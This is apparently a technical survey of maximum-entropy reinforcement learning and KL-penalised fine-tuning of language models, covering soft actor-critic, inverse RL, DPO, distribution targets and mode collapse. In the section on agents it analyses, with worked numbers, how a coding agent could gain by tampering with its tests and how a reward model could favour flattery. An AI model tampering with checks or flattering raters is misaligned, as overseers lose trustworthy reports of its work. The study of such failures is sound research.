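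In 2018, Haarnoja and others followed this method with soft actor-critic, which keeps the soft values but uses a simpler policy, normally a bell curve over actions, squashed to fit the allowed range. The agent can calculate this policy's density directly, but the policy can no longer represent choices such as "left or right, but not straight ahead". Soft actor-critic became a standard algorithm for simulated and real robots, and researchers still use it as a baseline. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) points out that many papers train a random policy, then evaluate it with the randomness removed. In those papers, the entropy bonus seems to be a training aid rather than part of the goal.

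### When inference mistakes luck for skill

Levine derives nearly the same policy from probability theory alone. At each step, a yes-or-no variable records whether the step was "optimal", and the probability of "yes" is exp(r(s, a)), with β = 1. This requires rewards of zero or less, but subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this without changing the result. (Treating exp(r) as an unnormalised weight also works.) We then assume that every step was optimal and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent took.

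The answer is a distribution over trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions. Each trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(total reward) times the probability of the environment's part in it. If the environment is deterministic, this reproduces the soft Bellman equations exactly. If it involves chance, the inference gives a different equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

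The average is now inside the logarithm, which gives good outcomes too much influence. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a coin toss that pays either 0 or 1.8. The coin toss is worth 0.9 on average, but the inference gives it a value of log((e^0 + e^1.8)/2), or about 1.26. After we subtract 1.8 from every reward, the probability of being optimal is 0.45 for the sure reward and 0.58 for the coin toss. The agent therefore chooses the coin toss 56% of the time.

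The mistake is like estimating a lottery's odds from the winning tickets alone. Among coin tosses that were "optimal", 86% gave a reward of 1.8, and an agent using exact inference plans as if the next toss had those odds. Levine explains that the agent effectively assumes it can influence the environment as well as its own actions, with only a limited penalty for doing so.

Exact inference can favor disastrous gambles. A gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of −100 has an average reward of −98.9, but at a temperature of β = 1, exact inference assigns it a value of 5.4 and ranks it above a certain reward of 5. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, because the value assigned to a gamble, β log E[exp(r/β)], approaches the reward of its best possible outcome as β approaches zero. At β = 0.1, the coin toss is valued at 1.73.

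Levine's solution uses variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest match from a restricted family. Here, the family contains only trajectories that follow the environment's real probabilities, so the agent can change its policy but not its luck. In the KL divergence from the allowed distribution to the exact answer, the environment's probabilities cancel. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising

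E[Σ (r(s, a) − log π(a|s))]

This is expected reward plus entropy, so the soft Bellman equations apply again, with the ordinary average over next states. The coin toss is worth 0.9 again, and the agent takes the sure reward 52% of the time.

The fix works, but it weakens the original argument. The restricted problem maximises a lower bound on the probability that every step was optimal. Eysenbach and Levine object that if maximising this probability leads to reckless behaviour unless we restrict the method, then we probably didn't want to maximise it in the first place. Inference provides useful algorithms, but it gives no reason for a designer to want an agent to act in proportion to exponentiated value.

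### Many bad actions and one good one

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 5.

| Temperature β | Chance of the best action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 4.78 |

At β = 1, the best action is 148 times as likely as any other single action, but the agent is still more likely to take one of the others. This is the right policy by the agent's own standard, which counts entropy as well as reward. The policy has an entropy of 6.40 and scores 7.05, while always taking the best action scores 5. With N bad actions, the best one has a probability of one half when its reward exceeds theirs by β log N, which happens here at β = 0.72.

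A small chance of error adds up over repeated choices. If an agent makes this choice 20 times at β = 0.5, it gets all 20 right only 41% of the time.

The problem is far larger for text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the exponential policy for a language model trained with an entropy bonus and no reference distribution. Gibberish can then get more total probability than sensible text. A reference distribution also helps with the 1,001 actions. If π0 gives the best action a probability of one half and the rest share the other half, the best action's probability at β = 1 rises from 13% to 99.3%.

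The extra variety is more useful when the agent doesn't know the values well. Early in training, the estimated advantage of 5 could easily be an error, and an agent that always takes the apparent best action may never find out. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right jar.

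Suppose the cookie has a 90% chance of being in the left jar, and the agent must use the same policy on every attempt. Eysenbach and Levine show that the policy that finds the cookie fastest on average chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that it holds the cookie. This policy looks left 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. It is the maximum-entropy policy for a reward equal to half the log of that probability, at β = 1. The randomness is useful here mainly because the agent has no memory. An agent that remembers where it has looked can try the left jar first and then the right, which takes 1.1 attempts on average.

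*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that varied actions can also protect an agent against certain sets of changes in its environment. Choosing worse actions has no such benefit when the values are well known and the environment is unlikely to change, and it is dangerous when mistakes can't be undone.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

We can also use the same model to infer rewards from behaviour. This problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, is ambiguous because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with the ambiguity by treating the observed paths as samples from a distribution proportional to exp(reward).

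Ziebart and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which for a driver's route might include miles of motorway and the number of left turns. Many distributions over routes have the same average features as the observed routes, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which again has the exponential form. The weights that make the observed routes most probable also make the distribution's average features match those of the observed routes.

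Training adjusts each weight using the slope of the log probability, which is the feature's average count in the data minus the average the model predicts. If drivers make two left turns per trip and the model predicts five, training lowers the reward for left turns. Once all the averages match, a system that follows the model earns the same expected reward as the drivers, whatever their true weights are, as long as their reward is a weighted sum of those features.

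Exponentiating the reward of whole paths gives different probabilities from exponentiating the value of each action. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a road before they split. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that exponentiates the ordinary value of each action gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. It would also give the routes different probabilities on the return trip if they branch differently from B. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw. But if the two routes that share a road are nearly identical, treating them as one option is closer to how people choose, as with the red and blue buses.

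They tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the model used 22 features. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips, then had it predict the routes of the rest from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
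|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Value of each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model is slightly better than the action-based model at predicting a single route, but its advantage is larger in the probabilities of real routes. The average log probability of a real route was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the action-based model, so a typical real route was about 2.9 times as probable under the first model.

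Roads are deterministic, because turning left always leads to the same street. For environments with chance, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the random events. The same formula makes Levine's agent too optimistic, and here it would distort the inferred rewards. Suppose a person follows the correct soft policy and takes the sure reward of 1 over the coin toss 52% of the time. Fitting a model that uses the coin's true payoffs but overvalues the toss at 1.26 would give an estimate of about 1.36 for the sure reward. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, which is more reasonable for driving than for gambling.

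### Telling people and policies apart

The taxi model required Z, the total weight of the routes it considered. Nobody can list all the paths a robot could take in an unfamiliar environment, so Z has to be estimated. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that one existing way of estimating Z is equivalent to generative adversarial networks, a well-known method for generating images.

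A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two models that train against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real data instead of the generator's work. If real data have density p and the generator has density q, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

A path that people are twice as likely to take as the generator gets a score of two thirds. In an ordinary GAN, nobody can calculate q(x), so the discriminator has to learn D as a whole. When q(x) is known, as it is for many robot policies, the discriminator needs to learn only p(x). Finn and colleagues give it the form exp(r(x))/Z, where r is a neural network and Z is an extra number that training adjusts. The log-odds that a path came from a person are then

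r(x) − log Z − log q(x)

They prove that training the discriminator gives a sampling estimate of Z, and that with this Z, the reward network changes exactly as it would in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The generator's loss is log Z minus both its expected reward and its entropy. So the generator is a maximum-entropy agent for the current reward, and by learning to imitate people it supplies the samples needed to estimate Z.

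We could instead train the policy directly to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible. Finn and colleagues argue that this works poorly when the policy is too simple to represent the data. If people pass an obstacle on either side, a policy limited to a single bell curve will cover both routes and put much of its probability in the middle, where the obstacle is. A flexible reward network can represent both routes. A generator trained on that reward tends to pick one route and avoid the obstacle, which makes its behaviour less varied but more realistic.

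The estimate of Z becomes unreliable if the generator never produces some kinds of high-reward paths. Finn and colleagues describe adding the human demonstrations to the samples as a remedy. This helps with high-reward paths that people took, but not with those that neither people nor the generator has tried.

### The cost of thinking

In models of people's choices, the temperature often stands for mistakes. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, turn this into a theory of how a limited agent should choose. Their example is an antelope fleeing a predator, which would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. Such an agent maximises

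(expected utility) − β KL(π‖π0)

As in Kuhn's argument, π0 describes what the agent would do without deliberating, and the solution is the tilted distribution. Ortega and Braun use β for the inverse temperature and call the objective a free energy, by analogy with physics. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) distinguishes this use of the term from its use in active inference.

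Three assumptions make the cost of narrowing down a set of options logarithmic. The cost depends only on the share of probability that remains, it increases as that share shrinks, and narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing in one. For example, going from 1,000 equally likely options to 10 and then to 1 must cost the same as going straight from 1,000 to 1. Up to a constant multiplier, only the negative logarithm satisfies all three assumptions.

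Ortega and Braun say that the agent doesn't solve the equation for the best trade-off between utility and thinking. It searches at random until it runs out of resources, and the equation is an observer's description of the result. This is their reply to the objection that the theory seems circular, since calculating the trade-off would itself take thinking and make the agent's task harder than simple maximisation.

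*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search procedure that produces choices exactly as the equation specifies. The agent draws an option from π0 and accepts it with probability exp((U − U*)/β), where U* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The agent doesn't need to calculate Z or compare options with one another, but it must know U*.

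For the 1,001 actions with a uniform π0, this search takes 129 draws on average at β = 1 and finds the best action 13% of the time. At β = 0.5 it takes 958 draws on average and finds the best action 96% of the time. Checking every action once would take 1,001 evaluations and always find the best one, so the random search saves almost no evaluations at the lower temperature. It does better when there are many options and many of them are good, because the number of draws depends on how common good options are under π0. Searching a billion options therefore takes no longer than searching a thousand with the same proportion of good ones.

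Ortega and colleagues make the theory's cost proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, so going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 adds the same cost as going from one to two. This differs from what a computer's owner would pay for the draws.

Ortega and Braun allow each point in a decision tree to have its own temperature, which helps explain why exact inference is optimistic. An agent's own choices get a low temperature because it can influence them. Chance events should get an infinite temperature, at which the formula β log E[exp(r/β)] becomes the ordinary average, but exact inference gives them the same temperature as the agent's choices. A negative temperature makes the agent pessimistic, which is one way to build in caution about an unreliable model of the world. At β = −1, for example, the coin toss for 0 or 1.8 is worth only 0.54.

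If an agent's actions vary only because its computation is limited, a designer with a faster computer should lower β. An agent that values entropy for its own sake would keep acting at random even with unlimited computation.

### Why valuing entropy breaks expected utility

The standard argument for maximising expected utility is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that an agent's preferences between lotteries match a ranking by expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these, independence, requires an agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

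Suppose tea and coffee are each worth 1. An agent that satisfies independence and is indifferent between them must also be indifferent between tea and a coin toss for tea or coffee, because tea is the same as a coin toss between tea and tea, and replacing one outcome with an equally good one makes no difference. A maximum-entropy agent at β = 1 values each drink at 1 but the coin toss at 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. No utilities for tea and coffee can produce that ranking, because the expected utility of the coin toss is their average, which can't be higher than both.

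*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual warning that other people can exploit an agent that violates the axioms. The agent in this section would pay 0.5 to swap a certain cup of tea for a random choice between tea and coffee. If it ended up with tea, it would pay another 0.5 to choose again. Each random choice brings a bonus of 0.69, so by its own standard the agent gains 0.19 each time. The designer, who cares only about drinks, loses 0.5 each time. The violation therefore wastes resources if the designer added the bonus only to help with training, but does no harm if variety really is valuable.

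Some theorists have tried to justify the bonus in its own right. Rommeswinkel (2025) drops the assumption that mixing an option with itself gives the same option back, so mixing itself can have value. The standard axioms then imply that this value is an entropy. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, separates chance from choice and applies independence only to chance. If a waiter tosses a coin to decide between tea and coffee, the result is worth 1. If the agent itself chooses at random with the same probabilities, the result is worth 1.69.

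For the agent's own choices, Pitis requires instead that the odds between two actions don't depend on what else is available, as in Luce's axiom, and that better actions are more likely. Together, these conditions lead to the exponential policy and the soft Bellman equations. Without Luce's condition, other kinds of bonus are possible. In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015), Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki study a broader family of agents that maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear term, and characterise it with a weaker version of Luce's condition.

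The argument for entropy in particular therefore depends on whether Luce's condition suits the agent. The condition is a poor fit if some of the agent's actions are nearly identical, like the red and blue buses.

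## Fine-tuning a generative model toward a reward-weighted target

Because an entropy bonus suits text badly, developers of language models usually measure change from the pretrained model π0 instead. They fine-tune a model π to maximise

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π0)

where E averages over the outputs of π. This looks like reward maximisation with a safety margin. It is also, exactly, an instruction to match the tilted distribution.

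### From a penalty to a target

Call the tilted distribution π*, so that π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z

Now substitute this for r in J. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)), so the π0 terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z is the same for every policy, as with the entropy bonus, so the best policy is the one closest to π*, which is π* itself if the model can represent it. The divergence in the penalty measures distance from the old model, while the one in the result measures distance from the target.

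In the example where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and π0 gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, setting β = 1 gives these results:

| Policy | Average reward | KL from π0 | J | KL from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, unchanged | 0.110 | 0 | 0.110 | 0.088 |
| π* (0.74, 0.20, 0.06) | 0.322 | 0.124 | 0.198 | 0 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 4.605 | −2.605 | 2.803 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to log Z, which is 0.198. Always choosing C earns the most reward, but C is so rare under π0 that the penalty outweighs the gain.

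In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert explains that developers estimate the penalty by generating text with the current model, computing the text's log probability under both the current model and the reference model, and subtracting. The first project to apply RLHF to language models set a target value for the divergence and let a controller change β by up to 2% per step, so the target distribution also moved during training. Developers later went back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

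### The pretrained model as a prior

In Bayesian inference, a prior gives the probability of each possibility before some evidence arrives. To get the posterior, we multiply each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescale the results so they sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this to fine-tuning, with the pretrained model π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

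This is literally true for some rewards. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a reply is inoffensive, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate. At β = 1, π* is then the distribution of the pretrained model's replies, given that they are inoffensive. If 30% of the pretrained model's replies are rude, and the classifier gives rude replies a 10% chance of being inoffensive and polite replies a 98% chance, then 4.2% of replies under π* are rude.

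Lowering β to 0.5 squares the classifier's estimates, as if two independent judges had both approved the reply, and the share falls to 0.4%. Setting β to 0.02 counts the same classifier's verdict as if it came from fifty independent judges. Repeating a verdict adds no information, so a low β gives the reward much more weight than one judgement deserves. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the update is infinite when there is no penalty at all, and the observation counts as "absolute truth".

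Most rewards are not log probabilities. The scale of a reward model trained on comparisons depends on how consistently people chose, so calling exp(r/β) "evidence" is partly a convention. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using its logarithm as the reward. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits how far training can move the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, training can raise the probability of one output relative to another by a factor of at most about 22,000.

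It can also be hard to tell what the model is being conditioned on. A reward of 1 whenever a cat is in a camera's view corresponds to a clear condition. But if the reward is how beautiful people find the image, the same scores could correspond to a more beautiful world, to the rater's particular tastes or to a flatterer trying to please the rater.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0). Part of an explanation follows from the formula for π*. If rewards under π0 follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is then σ√(2KL), which is the observed pattern. But this calculation compares ideal results at different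 values of β, whereas the experiments tracked a model during training.

### Choosing the target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues' main practical point is that fine-tuning involves two separate problems, and a developer can fail at either one. Modelling means choosing the distribution the outputs should follow, and inference means producing outputs that follow it.

Suppose a fine-tuned model outputs A, the worst option, 74% of the time. π* gives A that probability at β = 1, so the high rate isn't a sign that training failed, and more training won't lower it. To make A less frequent, the developer has to change β, the reward or π0. Now suppose the model always outputs C. As inference, this is a serious failure, because C should appear only 6% of the time. Someone who watched only the average reward, which is 2, would miss it. If the developer likes the result anyway, π* was the wrong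 target.

To tell the failures apart, a developer can sample from the target without training a model. The accept-or-reject search that Ortega and colleagues describe draws exact samples, and here it needs about six drafts from π0 for each accepted output. If the samples are bad, the target is wrong, and if they are good but the trained model's outputs are bad, training is at fault. For long texts and low β, the search can need far too many drafts, so this check works best on small problems or with approximate sampling methods.

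The two problems are not fully independent. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent π*. In that case, the training method influences which approximation the developer gets. In comments collected under *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, Korbak nevertheless considers modelling the more neglected problem, because researchers rarely write down and analyse the target distribution. Better inference algorithms, by contrast, are useful in many fields and will probably be developed anyway.

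### Solving for the reward: direct preference optimisation

The rearranged formula for r also leads to DPO, which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. Any policy π is the ideal result for some reward, namely β log(π(x)/π0(x)) plus a constant. Instead of learning a reward and then finding its ideal policy, DPO puts this expression straight into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π(a)/π0(a)) − β log(π(b)/π0(b)))

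The constant β log Z is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. Training then adjusts π to predict people's choices, without sampling from π.

The loss depends only on the difference between the answers, so it stays the same if both become ten times less probable. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that nobody compared. Lambert describes one remedy, an extra term in the loss that keeps the preferred answer probable in absolute terms. Another problem arises when everyone prefers the same answer in a pair. The best-fitting gap in reward is then infinite, and the pull towards π0 disappears for that pair, whatever the value of β. Dumoulin and colleagues point to a variant called identity preference optimisation, designed to keep the pull effective in such cases.

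How to interpret DPO's result depends on how people choose. With the three outcomes and the choice rates used earlier, DPO at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. If people judge outcomes relative to how common they are under π0, these probabilities are their preference density. If people follow the plain Luce rule, their preference density is 0.09, 0.245 and 0.665, and DPO's distribution is a product of experts, which is π0 multiplied by that density and rescaled. An outcome must then be reasonably probable under both to get a high probability from DPO.

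A developer who believes that people follow the Luce rule can change the loss to get a different mixture. Dumoulin and colleagues give a version whose ideal result is proportional to π0^(1−α) p*^α, where p* is the preference density. This result is the pretrained model at α = 0 and p* at α = 1. At α = 0.5 the three probabilities are 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16. Ordinary DPO has no equivalent of α, because π0 keeps its full weight whatever the value of β.

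### Targets for the whole distribution

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a dialogue system must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest

π*(x) = π0(x) b(x)/Z

where b(x) is 0 for text that contains a curse and 1 for everything else. (The paper prints these two values the wrong way round.) The model then never swears, and all other replies keep their relative probabilities.

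Some goals concern the outputs as a group. Suppose a model writes short biographies, 10% of them about women, and its developer wants 50%. No single biography can satisfy or violate this requirement. A system that simply maximised a reward for biographies of women would write about nobody else. Generative distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa and others introduced in 2021, lets a developer state the requirement directly. Among all distributions that meet it, the target is the one closest to π0:

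π*(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(λφ(x))

Here φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and the method sets λ so that 50% of the biographies are of women. This makes λ equal to log 9, or about 2.2.

This has the same form as a reward tilt, and a reward of 2.2 at β = 1 would give the same target. But GDC fixes the share instead of the reward, which matters when the pretrained model changes. If a newer model already writes 20% of its biographies about women, the reward of 2.2 would raise the share to 69%, whereas GDC would recalculate λ to keep the target at 50%. A developer who cares about the share should therefore specify it directly. Someone still has to choose the share, and checking it requires a large sample because a single output is almost no evidence of it.

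GDC minimises KL(π*‖π), which averages over the target, while KL-penalised training minimises KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's own outputs. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also averages over its target, the training data. Korbak and colleagues report that GDC performs comparably to KL-penalised training, although GDC is not equivalent to maximising any reward.

Developers can also condition a model on a chosen level of reward. Hubinger and colleagues discuss decision transformers, which predict the reward before they generate the output that earns it. A developer can set that prediction to request a good output instead of the best possible one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless developer could also request a reward far above any in the training data, which might be more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

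### Should the outputs be random?

Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we wouldn't want a language model to maximise it by producing only the single best text. They accept that people may want just one good output for a translation or a summary. But they argue that a full distribution still helps there, because it shows how uncertain the model is and lets people combine several samples, for example by taking the most common answer to a maths problem.

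Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in the online discussion of the argument, saying that developers should often aim for a policy with no randomness, one that picks whichever output looks best given the model's beliefs. If users want ten different samples, he argued, the reward should reflect that, for instance by scoring each solution on the assumption that all previous attempts failed. He saw staying close to web text as "more of a hack", but he valued the penalty as a training aid because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

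Korbak replied that web text contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values, and may already be roughly what people want. Learning to adjust it is then easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, and the reward model needs to be accurate only for text that resembles web text. Korbak added that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Another participant argued that staying close to existing data protects against bad feedback if people never become able to judge hard questions reliably, such as whether a complicated statement is true.

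The same participant also questioned whether developers should want a decision-maker at all. If they want a system that predicts the world well, the penalty makes fine-tuning select a particular conditional prediction. Hubinger and colleagues base a safety strategy on this idea, in which people use a model to predict, for example, what careful human researchers would write. A predictor that always gave the single most likely text would be a bad one, like a weather forecaster who always said "dry" in a town where it rains on 40% of days.

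For systems that give advice or take actions, Christiano has the better argument about whether outputs should vary. π* is the distribution of texts the pretrained model would have written, given that they turned out well. It doesn't give the probability that each text is the best. The penalty also doesn't reliably produce variety. If 95% of the pretrained model's love poems mention roses and all its poems are equally good, 95% of the poems under π* will mention roses.

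The replies are stronger on the other question, whether π0 should influence the result. If π0 makes a strange string a trillion times less likely than an ordinary one, the reward model must overrate the strange string by about 27.6β before the two become equally likely. This is useful protection as long as errors that large are rare enough, but it doesn't settle how a system should use π*. In the three-outcome example, the most probable output under π* is A, the worst one, so a developer who wants a single answer can't simply choose the most probable output.

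Korbak eventually described the disagreement as a philosophical one about whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of text. Korbak conceded that staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker.

### Agents that act over many steps

A language model that searches the web or runs programs is clearly a decision-maker. Replies from a search engine become part of the sequence, but the model doesn't control their contents. The identity still holds if x is the whole sequence of actions and results, but π* then assigns its own probabilities to the results too. π* makes favorable results more likely than they actually are, which is the optimism Levine found in exact inference.

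In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a coin toss for 0 or 1.8, suppose π0 picks each option half the time and β = 1. Every policy then has a divergence of at least 0.19 from π*, because no policy can influence the coin. Maximising J still gives the sensible answer, the soft policy that takes the sure reward 52% of the time. But this policy is no longer the posterior, so the Bayesian description is only approximate.

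A more serious concern is that the penalty may do little to restrict a model's long-term plans. The LessWrong post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, keeping the text natural, and that a model might still write beautiful paragraphs that lead to the conclusion that it should cheat.

The divergence penalty depends on how unusual an action is, regardless of how much damage it does. Suppose a coding agent tampers with its tests in one run out of 1,000 before fine-tuning. Making it tamper every time adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the divergence. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.35 units of reward, so tampering raises the objective if passing the tests is worth 1 and the agent would otherwise fail. Over a run of 10,000 tokens, the added divergence averages 0.0007 per token.

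Conditioning still offers some protection. Suppose that before fine-tuning, 1% of runs pass honestly, 0.1% pass by tampering and the rest fail. At β = 0.05, nearly every run under π* passes, but only 9% of them involve tampering, because the tilt preserves the ratio of honest passes to dishonest ones. If the task is too hard for any honest run to pass, almost every run under π* tampers, which is undesirable even though it is the correct Bayesian update on "the tests passed".

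### Training with little or no penalty

Korbak and colleagues argued that matching a distribution must be what makes KL-penalised training succeed, because reward maximisation without a divergence penalty degrades language models, while GDC works without reward maximisation. The first premise no longer holds in general. Many recent methods for training reasoning models and agents work without a penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the published methods for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. When training an agent called TMax, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

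One reason is that these systems often learn from automatic checks, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. Developers have tended to drop the penalty where they trust the feedback more. This fits Christiano's view that the penalty is a safeguard for training better than the view that staying close to π0 is part of the goal.

Even so, training without a penalty doesn't usually take a model arbitrarily far from π0. The model learns from its own samples, and Lambert cites research showing that this favours solutions close to the original model. Hubinger and colleagues note that stopping early also limits the divergence. They cite an experiment in which an explicit penalty gave more proxy reward than early stopping at the same divergence, but no more true reward. Korbak maintains that such methods can still be seen as updating a prior. Even if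 they can, there is no formula for the posterior without a known β, so a developer can't check whether training has reached it. Hubinger and colleagues also don't think the formal result carries over to these methods.

When the reward is pass-or-fail, π* approaches π0 restricted to the passing outputs as β approaches zero, with their relative probabilities unchanged. At exactly zero, any mixture of passing outputs is optimal, even one that always gives the same answer, so the mixture the model learns depends on the training process.

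*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of training still has a kind of target: the distribution of the current model's successful outputs. If the model passes 20% of the time, its divergence from that target is log 5, or about 1.61, and the divergence shrinks as the pass rate rises. An ideal step multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so repeated ideal steps would lead to π0 restricted to passing outputs, as the Bayesian reading predicts.

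In practice, each step uses a limited number of samples, and here the target moves with the model. If a model solves a problem by two equally good methods and is refitted to two of its own solutions, half the time both solutions use the same method and the other method disappears. The reward does not bring it back, whereas a fixed π0 would. Real updates are much smaller, but Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the same sampling noise reduces variety on average. They propose penalizing changes in the mixture of correct answers, which restricts improvement in the pass rate less than the usual penalty does.

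## Why training and sampling miss the intended distribution

Fine-tuned models often produce less varied outputs than the models they came from. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how language models trained on automatically checked answers often become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. This is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones. Sometimes the target distribution is itself narrow, so even a perfectly trained model would lack variety. In other cases the target is varied enough, but training doesn't reach it.

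### When the target is narrow

Z cancels when we compare two outputs, so their log-odds under the tilted distribution are

log(π*(x)/π*(y)) = log(π0(x)/π0(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that common settings produce a target distribution with little variety. Training can therefore reach its target exactly and still cause mode collapse.

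If two outputs are equally likely under π0, only the reward term affects their relative probability. At β = 0.001, a value developers often use, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output e^100, or about 10^43, times as probable. Few reward models are accurate enough to justify so large a difference, so one of two poems that readers like equally may effectively disappear. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every output keeps a probability above zero, even if that probability is as small as 10^−43.

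If two outputs have the same reward, they keep their original odds at any temperature β, as with the love poems about roses. Changing β can make two good outputs equally likely only if the rarer one has the higher reward. In one simulation, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula gives them equal probability at β = 0.132. Consistent with this, the favoured output switched from the common one to the rarer one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

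GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards to make the target more even. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), has three steps:

1. Set a threshold above which an output counts as good.
2. Among the good outputs in a training batch, find the one that is most probable under π0, and call it z.
3. Replace the reward of each good output x with r(z) + β log(π0(z)/π0(x)), and leave the other rewards unchanged.

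The added term exactly offsets the output's low probability under π0, so every good output has the same probability in the new target.

In the simplest test, a small language model had to write 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original model's odds. That explains why ordinary training didn't even out the two numbers, but not why it eliminated one of them. The runs that settled on 2 reversed the original odds, which is impossible under the target distribution at any β. At least part of the collapse therefore came from the training process.

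The gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. For a chatbot, MARA with the usual penalty raised the score assigned by a separate reward model from 1.28 to 1.45, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.88 to 4.14. Neither difference is much larger than its statistical error. In four tests of drug design, MARA found 3.7% to 12.5% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a leading method.

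Giving every good output the same probability brings back the problem of how to count outcomes, because an answer that can be worded in more ways gets more probability. MARA also removes π0's protection against reward errors, so a strange text that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold becomes as probable as the best ordinary answer.

### Forward and reverse KL

Training can also miss its target. When the model can't match the target exactly, the result depends on which divergence training minimises. KL-penalised training minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), while generative distributional control minimises the forward KL, KL(π*‖π).

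In a version of the earlier obstacle example, a robot should pass on the left and the right equally often, and only two policies are available.

| | Left | Hits obstacle | Right | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Mostly left | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

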